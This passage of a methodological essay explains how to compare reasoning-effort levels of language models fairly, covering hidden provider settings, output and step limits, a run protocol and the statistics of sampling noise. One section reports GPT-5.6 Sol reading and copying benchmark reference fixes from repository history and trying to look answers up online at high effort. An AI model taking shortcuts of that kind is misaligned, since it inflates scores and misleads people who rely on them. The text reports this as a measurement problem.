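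DeepSeek changes the requested effort level for V4 Pro on its own side, where a tester can't see it. If it was already doing this when Willison sent his pelican prompt, the straw hat in the "low" output and the musical notes in the "high" output came from the same setting and differed only by chance. DeepSeek has indicated that it will change this, and "low" will then refer to a different setting.

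One name can also refer to different settings at the same time. Older Claude models such as Claude Sonnet 4 take a thinking budget instead of an effort level, and Inspect sets that budget to 4,096 tokens for low effort and 16,000 for high. The Claude runs that Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues labelled "high" would count as low effort in Inspect, which is another reason not to apply that study's results to the high settings of current models.

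### Settings that nobody chose

If a request doesn't specify a level, the model runs at its default. The default was high for Claude Opus 5 and is medium for Claude Opus 5.5, so Anthropic warns that a request without a level runs one level lower on the newer model. A team that switched from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 without setting a level would change both the model and the level. If its bill fell, the team couldn't tell how much of the saving came from each. Running Opus 5.5 at both medium and high would separate the two effects.

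Default effort levels vary even more between makers. According to UK AISI, the default is max for Kimi K3, medium for GPT-6.1 Sol, minimal for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and none for Mistral Medium 3.5. *LLM Code Smells* (2026), a catalogue of common faults in programs that use language models, lists leaving the effort level unset as one, because nobody can later tie the results to a known configuration.

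A tester can also specify a setting and still get the default. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) reports that if a request to Gemini 3 contains only the older thinking budget, the model runs at its default level and returns no error. Someone who raised the budget from 1,000 tokens to 30,000 in ten steps would test the default ten times. The harness in that study drops or replaces any setting that a provider rejects and records what it dropped in every result file, but this doesn't catch settings that a provider accepts and ignores.

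Two settings can also interfere with each other. *Gpt-5.4 ignores reasoning_effort="none" when max_completion_tokens is used*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, describes a fault in one of the company's two interfaces. Setting the effort level to "none" worked unless the request also set an output limit. With a limit set, GPT-5.4 used all of it on reasoning and returned an empty answer. The same request worked through the other interface.

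With agents, the program that runs the model may choose the effort level. Epoch AI's *Terminal Bench* notes that some agent tools on that benchmark fix the level or adjust it during a run, in ways an evaluator can't inspect or correct. Evaluators may be unable to compare levels through such a tool.

Turning reasoning off can change other settings too, so a run at the level none is better treated as a separate configuration than as the lowest step of the effort scale. For example, OpenAI rejects a temperature setting, which controls how random the choice of each token is, when GPT-5.5 reasons at its default level, medium. Inspect therefore drops the setting at medium, with a warning, but sends it at none. A tester who set the temperature to zero would be comparing nearly repeatable runs at none with runs at medium that have the usual randomness. With Claude, according to Anthropic's *Steering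 thinking*, the provider adds a special system prompt whenever thinking is active.

Hu and Wang's comparison of token counts will reveal most of these faults if the tester uses a hard problem. GPT-5.6 models may use no reasoning tokens on an easy prompt, even at high effort. If the token counts at two levels look the same on a hard problem too, the next step is to check the request the harness sent.

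When two effort levels are far apart, scores can help check whether the setting took effect. UK AISI lists "none" as an unsupported value on Together, which Sun and colleagues used to run most of their open models, so their runs at "none" may not have turned reasoning off. But GLM-5.2 scored 46.0% on AIME at "none" and 86.3% at "high", a gap that would be very hard to explain if both sets of runs had used the same setting.

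### Limits that longer runs reach first

Reasoning usually counts towards the output limit, so a limit that fits an answer comfortably at low effort may cut it off at xhigh. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, the limit can also determine how much reasoning a level allows. Some models need a thinking budget instead of a level. For these, OpenRouter's *Reasoning Tokens* gives a formula based on the output limit $M$ and a ratio $r$ for each level:

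$$\text{budget} = \max\{\min(rM,\ 128{,}000),\ 1{,}024\}.$$

With an output limit of 16,000 tokens, the formula gives:

| Level | Ratio | Tokens for reasoning | Tokens left for the answer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| low | 0.2 | 3,200 | 12,800 |
| medium | 0.5 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| high | 0.8 | 12,800 | 3,200 |
| xhigh or max | 0.95 | 15,200 | 800 |

The reasoning budget is a maximum, so a model that stops reasoning early has more tokens left for its answer. But if a hard problem uses the whole budget at xhigh, only 800 tokens remain. Claude Fable 5.1's plainest pelican drawing took nearly 2,000 tokens, so one of that length wouldn't fit. To guarantee 4,000 tokens for an answer at xhigh, the tester would need a limit of $4{,}000/0.05 = 80{,}000$ tokens.

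Under the formula, the same label can also mean different reasoning budgets. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, low allows $0.2 \times 64{,}000 = 12{,}800$ tokens of reasoning, as many as high allows with a limit of 16,000. Two people could publish results for the same model at "low" with budgets that differ by a factor of four.

Models with built-in effort levels don't need this formula, but they can still reach the output limit before they finish. Anthropic says that Claude is more likely to do so at high effort and above. OpenAI returns such a response with the status "incomplete", sometimes without any visible text, and recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when starting out. Token counts also show when this has happened. In OpenRouter's example, a request with a limit of 300 tokens was billed for 302 output tokens, 301 of them for reasoning, which left one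 token for the answer.

A small share of runs cut off by the limit can reverse a result. Suppose that 80% of finished runs are right at low effort and 88% at high effort, but the limit cuts off 2% of runs at low effort and 15% at high effort. If the cut-off runs count as failures, low effort scores $0.98 \times 80 = 78.4\%$ and high effort scores $0.85 \times 88 = 74.8\%$. Excluding those runs would also bias the comparison, because the longest runs tend to be on the hardest problems and high effort would then be scored on an easier set. It is better to raise the limit and rerun every level. If that costs too much, the tester should report how many runs hit the limit at each level.

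#### Limits on steps

For agents, a cap on the number of steps can have the same effect. *CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark of agents that operate computers, compared low and high effort for ten models. Five improved at high effort, four didn't change, and Gemini 3.5 Flash fell from 13.5% to 3.0%. It reached the 20-step cap on 91.9% of its failed rounds because it kept repeating the same reasoning. The decline holds for anyone who will also stop the agent after 20 steps, but it's unclear whether Gemini would have done better with a higher cap or continued to repeat itself.

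The effect of a turn limit depends on the task. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) found that agents took more turns at higher effort on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, the number of turns hardly changed, but the models wrote more in each one. A turn limit would therefore put high effort at a disadvantage mainly in the software tasks.

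A limit on actions can also affect runs at low effort. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), all 11 of Claude Sonnet 5's failed runs at low effort reached the limit of 100 actions, while all 27 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's ended because the model gave up early. A higher limit might have let some of Claude's runs succeed but wouldn't have helped Gemini's, and readers couldn't tell this from the benchmark's scores alone.

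Long reasoning also fills a model's context window, which nobody can enlarge. On the data-analysis tasks of *Argo-Bench* (2026), all 65 runs that exhausted the window came from Qwen 3.8 Max, whose window is shorter than the other models'. Qwen scored 26.3 at medium effort and 24.4 at high. The drop is within the margin of error, so *Argo-Bench* doesn't attribute it to effort, but a full window could plausibly have caused some of it.

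#### Limits on time

Whether a run finishes within a time limit depends on the speed of the server as well as the length of the run. In 15 minutes, a model can write 72,000 tokens at 80 tokens a second, but only 36,000 at 40. Claude Fable 5.1's pelican at max took about 66,000 tokens, so it would have finished on the faster server and run out of time on the slower one.

Terminal-Bench (2025) states that "timeouts affect task difficulty," and once replaced a leading submission's score with a footnote because the company behind it had changed the time limits. When Sun and colleagues ran Terminal-Bench 2.1, they extended the limits for their open models by a factor of 3 for GLM-5.2 and Inkling, 5 for Kimi K3 and 9 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. They kept each model's limit the same at every effort level, so a run at max had to fit more work into the same time, which may have contributed to Kimi K3's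 lower score at max than at high.

A cleaner solution is to make the time limit so long that it rarely matters. Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives every task eight hours, and the strongest models rarely or never run out of time. Claude Sonnet 5 still sometimes ran out. It used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5.

#### Limits on spending

On SWE-Bench Pro, Sun and colleagues counted a run as a failure if it passed the tests but cost more than $5. This rule can only lower the pass rate of expensive runs, most of which are at high effort. Sol's runs on the benchmark cost $1,142.70 altogether, or about $2.60 each across 44 tasks, five settings and two versions of the benchmark. Runs at xhigh probably cost more than the average, so some may well have exceeded $5.

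A company that would never pay more than $5 for a repair should count a $6 repair as a failure, but someone who wants to know whether xhigh can solve harder bugs should count it as a success. If the harness lets runs continue past $5 and stores the cost separately from the test result, both can use the same data. Scale AI's public *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard lists runs with no cost limit and a 250-turn limit, so its scores aren't directly comparable with those of Sun and colleagues.

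### Extra effort that goes into finding the answer

Higher effort can also raise a score in ways that won't carry over to the user's own work. In the original SWE-Bench Pro, the repository's history could contain the reference fix, the change that solves the task. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol read this fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh (7 and 33 of the 44 tasks). In the corrected version, which also restricts network access, Sol's score fell from 77.3% to 59.1% at xhigh and from 61.4% to 59.1% at low.

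The correction therefore removed Sol's entire gain from higher effort. Subtracting the score at low from the score at xhigh shows how the gain changed, in percentage points, for the four models with both levels:

| Model | Gain in the original version | Gain in the corrected version |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 45.5 | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 15.9 | 11.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15.9 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.0 | −6.8 |

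A buyer who saw only the original scores might pay for xhigh on all four models. The corrected scores give much less reason to do so, although 44 tasks with one run each are too few to establish that Terra improves or that Claude Sonnet 5 gets worse.

The corrected scores may slightly understate what Sol can do at xhigh. Sol still tried to look up answers online on 68.2% of the corrected tasks at xhigh, compared with 9.1% at low, and the network restrictions blocked every attempt. Those attempts used time and money that Sol might otherwise have spent on the problem. Also, reading the reference fix doesn't prove that Sol needed it. On one task at xhigh, Sol had already written its own repair when it found the reference fix and copied that instead. With reasoning off, Sol solved the same task without the reference fix at less than a fifth of the cost.

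All of these runs count as successes in a table of results. To find out how the model succeeded, a tester has to read a sample of the successful runs at each level. If the runs at the higher level relied on something that won't be available in real work, such as a finished solution, the tester should remove it and run both levels again.

### Wording that changes the amount of reasoning

The prompt can change the amount of reasoning as much as the setting does. Raindrop's *Think harder* reports a test on three easy mathematics problems, with and without the instruction "Think hard about this problem. Be thorough and check your work carefully." At low effort, the instruction raised GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning from 60 tokens to 114, about the same as the 113 it used at high effort without the instruction. Claude Opus 5's total output rose from 424 tokens to 704 at low effort, more than the 662 it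 used at high effort without the instruction. But its reasoning grew only from 42 tokens to 54, so most of the extra text was in the visible answer.

Raindrop's test shows that a tester who writes "answer quickly" in the low-effort prompt and "be thorough" in the high-effort one can't attribute the difference to the setting. But the test involved very small amounts of reasoning and measured length, not accuracy, so it doesn't show that a sentence in the prompt can replace the effort setting on hard problems.

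Using the same instruction at every level makes the comparison fair, but the instruction can change the result. Without it, Sol used $144/60 = 2.4$ times as many reasoning tokens at max as at low. With it, the ratio was $210/114 \approx 1.8$, because the instruction raised token use by a larger proportion at low. The best prompt for the comparison is therefore the one the user intends to use afterwards, worded identically at every level.

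Sometimes it makes sense to change the effort level and the prompt wording together. For example, Anthropic suggests adding a sentence about careful thinking when a user has to keep Claude Opus 4.7 at low effort for speed. A tester can include that combination in the sweep as a separate configuration, alongside low effort with the ordinary prompt.

### A protocol for the runs

The following procedure avoids most of these problems:

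```
levels = ["low", "medium", "high", "xhigh"]

for repeat in 1..R:
    for task in shuffle(tasks):
        for level in shuffle(levels):
            request = {model, task.prompt, effort: level,
                       output_limit: 128000, history: none}
            reply = send(request)
            save(request, reply, score(task, reply))
```

Each run starts a fresh conversation. This matters more than it used to because, according to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 models by default include available reasoning from earlier turns when answering later ones. If a tester asks a question at low effort and then repeats it at high effort in the same conversation, the second run starts with the first run's answer and reasoning.

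This example uses the same output limit that Sun and colleagues used for AIME and GPQA. The limit is generous, but Claude Fable 5.2's failed drawing at max shows that a model can still reach it. On OpenRouter, the tester should also check whether the model needs a thinking budget, because the output limit will then set the amount of reasoning.

Shuffling the levels within each task keeps changes over time from looking like effects of effort. If a tester runs low on Monday and high on Tuesday, and the provider updates the model overnight, the tester can't tell whether the update or the setting caused a difference in the results. DeepSeek's planned change to low effort on V4 Pro would be such an update. Running all the levels of a task close together also means that a tester who runs out of money halfway has a complete comparison for some of the tasks, rather than results at low effort and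 none at high.

Sun and colleagues allowed up to five attempts on AIME and GPQA when a request hit an API error, and counted refusals on GPQA as wrong answers. This distinction is reasonable because the server causes API errors, while the model causes refusals. The retries should still be reported, since long requests have more time to hit an error and a user at xhigh may see more errors than the final scores suggest.

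### What to store

Every run should produce one row containing the prompt (including any system prompt), the requested and returned model, the requested and sent effort level, all limits (including those on steps, time and spending), the date, and the position in the running order. The row should also contain the raw response, the reasoning summary, the token counts, the cost, the time taken, the reason the model stopped, and the outcome.

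According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6*, a request for the model "gpt-5.6" goes to GPT-5.6 Sol, so the name in the request doesn't identify the model precisely. The recorded effort level should come from the request as it left the harness, after any conversion. If a provider changes the level on its own servers, the token counts and the date may be the only clues.

OpenAI includes a reasoning summary with its models' responses only when the user requests one. A missing summary isn't evidence that the model didn't reason, as Willison's logging fault showed. The usage record is a better guide to whether the model reasoned.

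Token counts should list cached input separately so that readers can correct for its effect on cost. Providers can store the beginning of a prompt and charge less when a later request repeats it. With Claude, changing the overall effort level between requests can make the stored text unusable. In one of Anthropic's examples, a second request at the same level read 3,546 tokens from the cache, while a third at a different level read none and stored them again. The first run at each level may therefore cost more than later ones.

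Here are three rows from an invented comparison, without the longer fields. The model costs $10 per million output tokens, its harness sends "low" when the setting is "minimal", and the tester has set the output limit too low, at 16,000 tokens. A 1 in the last column means the run succeeded.

| Order | Task | Requested level | Sent level | Reasoning tokens | Output tokens | Cost | Time | Stop reason | Passed |
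|---:|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|---:|
| 1 | matrix script | minimal | low | 300 | 420 | 0.42 cents | 5 s | finished | 1 |
| 2 | matrix script | high | high | 16,000 | 16,000 | 16.00 cents | 200 s | output limit | 0 |
| 3 | matrix script | low | low | 430 | 580 | 0.58 cents | 7 s | finished | 0 |

To compare levels, the tester groups the rows by the level sent. In Python's pandas library, with the table stored as `runs`, this takes a few lines:

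```
runs["cut_off"] = runs["stop_reason"] == "output limit"

runs.groupby("sent_level").agg(
    runs=("passed", "size"), passed=("passed", "sum"),
    cut_off=("cut_off", "sum"), mean_tokens=("output_tokens", "mean"),
    mean_cost=("cost", "mean"))

runs.pivot_table(index="task", columns="sent_level", values="passed")
```

The second command produces one row per level:

| Sent level | Runs | Passed | Cut off | Mean output tokens | Mean cost |
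|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| low | 2 | 1 | 0 | 500 | 0.5 cents |
| high | 1 | 0 | 1 | 16,000 | 16.0 cents |

The last command produces a table with one row per task and one column per level. Each cell contains the share of runs that succeeded. With one run per level, the tester can count gained and lost tasks from this table alone.

The runs labelled minimal and low had identical settings, but the minimal run passed and the low run failed. The "cut off" column shows that the high run ended before it finished its answer. Grouping these three rows by the level requested would misleadingly suggest that minimal effort succeeds where low and high fail.

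## How much of a difference between levels is sampling noise

Luck affects the scores even when runs differ only in effort level. Suppose a tester sends one prompt once at each of five equally good levels and scores each output out of 100. The highest effort level will get the best score one time in five. The five scores can fall in $5! = 120$ equally likely orders, so one time in 120 they will rise with every increase in effort.

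Pass-or-fail results produce a tidy pattern more often. If the model has a 0.5 probability of success at every level, all 32 patterns of passes and failures are equally likely. In four of them, the model fails up to some level and passes at every level above it. One tester in eight would see such a pattern and could easily conclude that the task needs, for example, at least high effort.

A perfect rise over five levels is fairly good evidence that effort helps, provided the tester made only that one comparison. Someone who tests ten models has about an 8% chance ($1 - (119/120)^{10}$) of seeing at least one perfect rise even if effort has no effect, and will probably share that result. The order of the scores also doesn't show how large the improvement is, which takes repeated runs to estimate.

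### How many runs one prompt needs

Each run either succeeds or fails, so its result has a variance of $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the success probability. Averaging $n$ runs divides the variance by $n$, and subtracting one level's average from the other's adds the two variances. If both levels have about the same success probability, the standard error of the difference, which is its typical distance from the truth, is

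$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With $p = 0.5$ and five runs per level, the standard error of the difference between two levels is $\sqrt{0.5/5} \approx 0.32$, or 32 percentage points. Four successes at high effort and two at low effort would be a 40-point gap, which is only 1.3 standard errors from zero.

A tester can also turn the formula round and ask how many runs will reveal a difference of a given size. Power is the chance that an experiment detects a difference that really exists. For 80% power at the customary 0.05 threshold, a difference of $\delta$ requires

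$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 2p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

runs at each level. With $p = 0.5$, a 30-point difference takes $7.84 \times 0.5/0.09 \approx 44$ runs and a 10-point difference takes about 390. The requirement is lower when success is very likely or very unlikely. At $p = 0.9$, a 10-point difference takes about 140.

At the prices of Claude Fable 5.1's pelican drawings, 44 runs at low and 44 at max would cost about $150, nearly all of it for max. The tester can save money by running low more often and max less often. For a given budget, the estimated difference is most precise when the number of runs at each level is inversely proportional to the square root of the price per run. Max cost 33 times as much as low, so the tester should run low about $\sqrt{33} \approx 5.7$ times for each run at max. With 148 runs at low and 26 at max, the estimate is as precise as with 44 at each level,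 but the total cost is about $101.

### Small samples and scores near 100%

These formulas work badly with only a few runs. If a model succeeds in all five runs, the estimated $p$ is 1 and the estimated standard error is zero, as if the next run were certain to succeed. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that confidence intervals that rely on the central limit theorem (CLT) are usually too narrow for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions. The theorem justifies treating an average as normally distributed when the sample is large.

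They simulated 80,000 small evaluations with known success rates and counted how often each type of interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval did so 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, also fell short in small samples. The Wilson interval, a different formula for the same purpose, performed well at every sample size and takes one line of Python:

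```
from scipy.stats import binomtest
binomtest(5, 5).proportion_ci(method="wilson")      # 0.57 to 1.00
binomtest(167, 169).proportion_ci(method="wilson")  # 0.958 to 0.997
```

Five successes in five runs are therefore compatible with a success probability as low as 57%. The other line uses Willison's addition test, in which Qwen 3.8 27B got 167 of 169 sums right at medium effort. The usual formula would give an interval from 97.2% to 100.4%, which exceeds the maximum possible score of 100%.

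Willison ran only one sum for each combination of lengths, and one correct answer is compatible with any success probability from 21% to 100%. If the two mistakes were luck, a second run of all 169 sums would again contain exactly two mistakes only about 27% of the time, almost certainly on different sums. If those two sums are especially hard for the model, it might fail them again. Willison could check with only 40 more runs, 20 for each of those two sums.

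When two levels have only a few runs each, an exact test is a safer way to compare them than the standard error. Suppose a model succeeds in four of five runs at high and one of five at low. If the level made no difference, the five successes would be equally likely to fall on any five of the ten runs. There are 252 ways to choose those five runs, and 26 of them put at least four successes at high. Including splits at least as uneven in the other direction gives a p-value of $52/252 \approx 0.21$, so this 60-point gap is not convincing evidence that the levels differ.

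Bowyer and colleagues consider this calculation, Fisher's exact test, too cautious for small samples and prefer a Bayesian one. It starts with a prior, which describes the success rates the tester considered plausible before seeing the data, and updates that prior with the results. With their uniform prior, under which every success rate is equally plausible and the two rates are unrelated, the same results give a 96% probability that high is better. That is probably too high for two effort levels of one model, because the two rates are related. A tester who knows that a model succeeds 80% of the time at low should expect something fairly close to 80% at high.

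### From one prompt to many tasks

A comparison of effort levels on a kind of task, rather than on one prompt, also depends on which tasks the tester happened to pick. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger population and derives a formula that covers both this source of chance and the randomness in the model's answers.

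Suppose a tester runs $N$ tasks $K$ times at each of two levels. On each task, the observed difference in success rates equals the true effect $\Delta p(i)$ plus luck. The true effects vary from task to task, with a variance of $\omega^2$. The luck comes from the runs. Write $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ for the average of $p(1-p)$ over tasks at the lower and higher level. Averaging $K$ runs divides each by $K$, and averaging over $N$ independent tasks divides everything by $N$:

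$$\text{variance of the average difference} = \frac{1}{N}\left(\omega^2 + \frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}{K}\right).$$

For example, if $\omega^2 = 0.02$, the effect on a task typically differs from the average effect by about 14 points. Each within-task variance would be 0.05 if the model had an even chance of success on a fifth of the tasks and always gave the same result on the rest. With these values, the variance of the estimated difference is $(0.02 + 0.10/5)/30 \approx 0.0013$ for 30 tasks run five times and $(0.02 + 0.10)/150 = 0.0008$ for 150 tasks run once. The standard errors are 3.7 and 2.8 points, so 150 separate tasks give a more precise estimate with the same number of runs.

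| Tasks | Runs per task at each level | Standard error | Difference detectable with 80% power |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 30 | 1 | 6.3 points | 17.7 points |
| 30 | 5 | 3.7 points | 10.2 points |
| 30 | unlimited | 2.6 points | 7.2 points |
| 150 | 1 | 2.8 points | 7.9 points |
| 150 | 5 | 1.6 points | 4.6 points |

These values are realistic. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) compared ways of prompting small Qwen models on 150 mathematics questions and measured standard errors of 1.3 to 3.2 points for paired differences. With errors of that size, a one-point gain between xhigh and max would be indistinguishable from sampling noise.

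After the experiment, the tester can calculate the standard error without knowing $\omega^2$ or the within-task variances. It is the standard deviation of the per-task differences in success rate, divided by $\sqrt{N}$, and those differences already include both sources of chance. The separate values matter for planning, and estimating them takes at least two runs per task, because a single success doesn't show whether the model always solves the task or got lucky.

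### When to add tasks and when to add repeats

If new tasks take no extra effort to obtain and the total number of runs is fixed, one run per task gives the most precise estimate. With $B$ runs per level, $N = B/K$ and the variance is $(K\omega^2 + \sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2)/B$, which grows with $K$. This is because repeating a task reduces only the noise from its runs, while running a new one also reduces the noise from the choice of tasks.

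Good tasks are rarely free, however. Someone has to write each one, check it and build a way to score it. If a task costs $c_t$ to prepare and $c_r$ to run once at both levels, the variance for a given budget is smallest when

$$K = \sqrt{\frac{(\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2)\,c_t}{\omega^2\,c_r}}.$$

With the values above, if each pair of runs costs $1, a task that costs $20 to prepare is worth running $\sqrt{5 \times 20} = 10$ times at each level, and a task that costs $1 to prepare is worth running about twice.

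This adapts a formula for single scores from *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026). They ran 16 models five times on 99 recent programming problems, with each of two prompts. Even unlimited repeats would narrow the interval around a score by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the model that varied most, because on average a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. The runs used a temperature of 0.3, which makes unlikely tokens rarer than at the usual setting of 1, so repeats might help more at 1.

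*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Across more than 100,000 pairs of models, random variation between runs usually added more uncertainty to a paired comparison than the choice of tasks did, so averaging repeated runs reduced the uncertainty a great deal. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models had to differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant without pairing or averaging, by 8 points with pairing alone, and by 2 to 4 points with both.

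Both results are right, because one applies to a single score and the other to the difference between two levels. Much of the variance in a single score comes from some tasks being harder than others, and repeating the tasks doesn't reduce it. When two levels are compared on the same tasks, the effect of difficulty mostly cancels, so luck between runs makes up a much larger share of the remaining variance. In the example above, unlimited repeats would narrow the interval for the difference by 59%. Zhou and colleagues' advice to spend the money on new problems therefore applies to someone who reports one score, while a tester who compares effort levels on a small set of tasks should usually repeat them.

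Wang compared models rather than effort levels, but one comparison was between two similar models, versions trained from the same starting point. For that pair, the choice of tasks contributed only about a sixth as much to the standard error as random variation between runs. Neighbouring effort levels may be as similar. On DeepSWE, GLM-5.2's average squared change in success probability from high to max was about 0.008, so $\omega^2$ can't be larger than that. For GPT-5.6 Sol from low to xhigh, the limit is 0.141, and a tester comparing levels that far apart may get more from new tasks.

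The choice also depends on what the tester wants to know. A company with 30 recurring jobs may only care about those 30, in which case adding 120 unrelated tasks would not help. The $\omega^2$ term then drops out because the company is not sampling new tasks, and five runs of each job give a standard error of $\sqrt{0.10/150} \approx 2.6$ points.

#### Tasks that resemble each other

The formula assumes that the tasks are independent. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measures how much scores vary when they aren't. In one benchmark of school mathematics, each template produces many problems with different names and numbers. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems were ten variants from each of ten templates. The second figure is larger because a model that can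 solve one variant can usually solve the rest.

The usual correction multiplies the variance by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of tasks from each source and $\rho$ is the correlation between tasks from the same source. For software repositories, Qiu found a typical $\rho$ of 0.034. Sun and colleagues took four tasks from each of 11 repositories, so the correction would be $1 + 3 \times 0.034 \approx 1.10$, and their 44 tasks would give about as much information as 40 independent ones. The loss is probably smaller when comparing two levels, because much of the similarity within a repository came from difficulty, which mostly cancels. It would be larger if extra effort helped in some repositories and not in others.

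### Resampling whole tasks

Costs don't follow the tidy pattern of passes and failures. A few runs can cost ten times as much as the rest, and no simple formula gives their variance in advance. The bootstrap estimates the uncertainty from the results themselves. For 30 tasks with five runs at each level, it works like this:

1. Draw 30 tasks at random from the original 30, putting each one back after it is drawn, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
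2. Bring along all ten runs of every task drawn, and compute the difference between the levels.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

With the results in two tables, `low` and `high`, that have one row per task and one column per run, the code is short:

```
import numpy as np
rng = np.random.default_rng(1)

diff = high.mean(axis=1) - low.mean(axis=1)     # one number per task
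picks = rng.integers(0, len(diff), size=(10_000, len(diff)))
np.percentile(diff[picks].mean(axis=1), [2.5, 97.5])
```

The draw has to take whole tasks because runs of the same problem are not independent samples of problems. Zhou and colleagues calculated the effect of treating 495 runs of 99 problems as independent. The resulting interval for a model's score is about half as wide as it should be for a claim about new problems. It is about twice as wide as it should be for a claim about only those 99 problems, because it counts stable differences in difficulty between problems as chance variation.

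If the tasks come in groups, the tester should resample whole groups, but this needs a fair number of groups. When Qiu drew 40 tasks from eight repositories and resampled by repository, the 95% intervals contained the true score 91% of the time. With two repositories they contained it 53% of the time, and with one they never did, because every resample was the same. The tester can instead estimate $\rho$ from earlier models' results on the same benchmark and use it to widen the intervals. Intervals that Qiu widened this way worked even with one repository.

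### The same setting under two names

Comparing a setting with itself shows more directly how large a difference chance can produce. *The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) in effect reports such a comparison, although it was not meant as one. On July 18, 2026, Moon sent the 30 problems of AIME 2026 to Claude Sonnet 5 five times with the effort level set to high and five times with no level specified.

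Sonnet 5's default effort level is high, and according to Anthropic's documentation, setting it explicitly produces "exactly the same behavior" as omitting it. Moon knew this but regards the two requests as "distinct request contracts within one model", because a buyer can't see what the provider does with each. Moon fixed the prompt, scoring program and statistical plan before looking at the results, and counted every paid call in the totals, including those with wrong or empty answers. All calls had an output limit of 64,000 tokens, and none came close enough for it to matter.

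| | High stated | Effort omitted |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct answers | 139 of 150 | 137 of 150 |
| Calls that used reasoning tokens | 141 of 150 | 140 of 150 |
| Median cost per call | 4.17 cents | 4.09 cents |
| Mean cost per call | 8.03 cents | 7.00 cents |
| Cost exceeded by 5% of calls | 31.74 cents | 24.43 cents |
| Most expensive call | 58.65 cents | 53.29 cents |

Accuracy was 1.3 points higher with high stated (95% interval −2.7 to +4.7), as one would expect from identical settings. More surprisingly, cost was $0.0103 per call, or 15%, higher with high stated, and the interval of $0.0020 to $0.0197 excludes zero. A reader who didn't know from the documentation that the settings are identical would probably conclude that stating high effort makes Sonnet 5 more expensive.

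Chance could have produced this result in several ways. Even a perfect 95% interval misses the true value one time in 20, and checking both accuracy and cost gives nearly two chances in 20 of finding a difference that isn't there. Moon computed the intervals by resampling whole problems, which is the right method, but had only 30 problems. Bowyer and colleagues' simulations suggest that bootstrap intervals are too narrow for samples of that size, and a few very expensive calls probably make this worse.

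Costs were very uneven across calls. The median cost per call differed by less than a tenth of a cent, so nearly all the gap came from the expensive calls. On problem 11, all five calls with effort omitted gave a wrong answer almost immediately, for 0.06 cents each. With effort explicitly set to high, the model usually did the same, but on one call it worked the problem out and got it right, which cost 39.19 cents. The total gap over 150 calls was $150 \times \$0.01031 \approx \$1.55$, so that call accounts for about a quarter of it. It also produced one of the two extra correct answers.

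The bootstrap partly accounts for such calls. Problem 11 is missing from about 36% of the resamples ($(29/30)^{30}$) and appears at least twice in about 26%, which widens the interval. But resampling can't account for an expensive call that could have happened but didn't. If a call with effort omitted had also worked through problem 11 at a similar price, the gap would have shrunk by a quarter, and nothing in the recorded results for that setting shows that this was possible.

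The order of the requests is another possible cause. Moon always sent the request with high stated before its partner, so any effect of order would look like an effect of the wording. A discount on the second request because the provider had stored the prompt can't explain the gap, which was more than a cent, since the cheapest calls on problem 11 cost 0.06 cents in total, input included. A change in the service between the two requests is harder to rule out, and Moon acknowledges that the design can't separate it from the form of the request.

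It's also possible that the documentation is wrong and the two forms behave differently. Luck seems more likely, because much of the gap came from a few calls and the typical call changed little. Repeating the experiment in random order on more problems would show which explanation is right. If the gap was luck, the request without a level would be as likely to cost more in a repeat as the request with one.

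Either way, a 15% difference in cost between two effort levels of Sonnet 5 on 30 problems is weak evidence of a real difference, because two settings that Anthropic describes as identical differed by as much. Sun and colleagues measured a threefold rise in cost for Sonnet 5 between low and xhigh on Terminal-Bench, which is far too large to dismiss for this reason.

#### Adding a same-setting comparison to a sweep

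Any tester can measure sampling noise by listing one level twice, for example as "high A" and "high B", and sending both as high. Shuffling them with the other levels exposes them all to the same server conditions. If high A and high B differ by 4 points, and high and xhigh differ by 3, the test gives no reason to pay for xhigh.

A tester who has already run each task several times can measure the noise without more runs by comparing the first run at high with the second, task by task. Any tasks gained or lost between those runs are due to chance. With an average $p(1-p)$ of 0.05, about 5% of tasks would be lost and another 5% gained. If 7 of 150 tasks are lost between two runs at high and 8 are lost between high and xhigh, sampling noise is enough to explain the losses at xhigh.

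### A measured noise floor

*DecoyCount* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured the noise before comparing scores. Its benchmark asks models to count objects in 1,586 images, each of which suggests a particular wrong answer, such as a number printed on a box of bottles. Six models were run three times with each of three kinds of prompt. Pooled over the 18 combinations, the standard deviation between repeats was 0.70 points. Two single runs therefore have to differ by about $1.96 \times \sqrt{2} \times 0.70 \approx 1.9$ points to be distinguishable from noise. The paper gives this threshold as 1.93 and describes any smaller difference as flat.

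This noise floor helps to interpret their own test of reasoning length. They ran the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next with reasoning off and with increasing thinking budgets, and averaged three runs at each setting:

| Thinking budget | Accuracy | Change from the row above |
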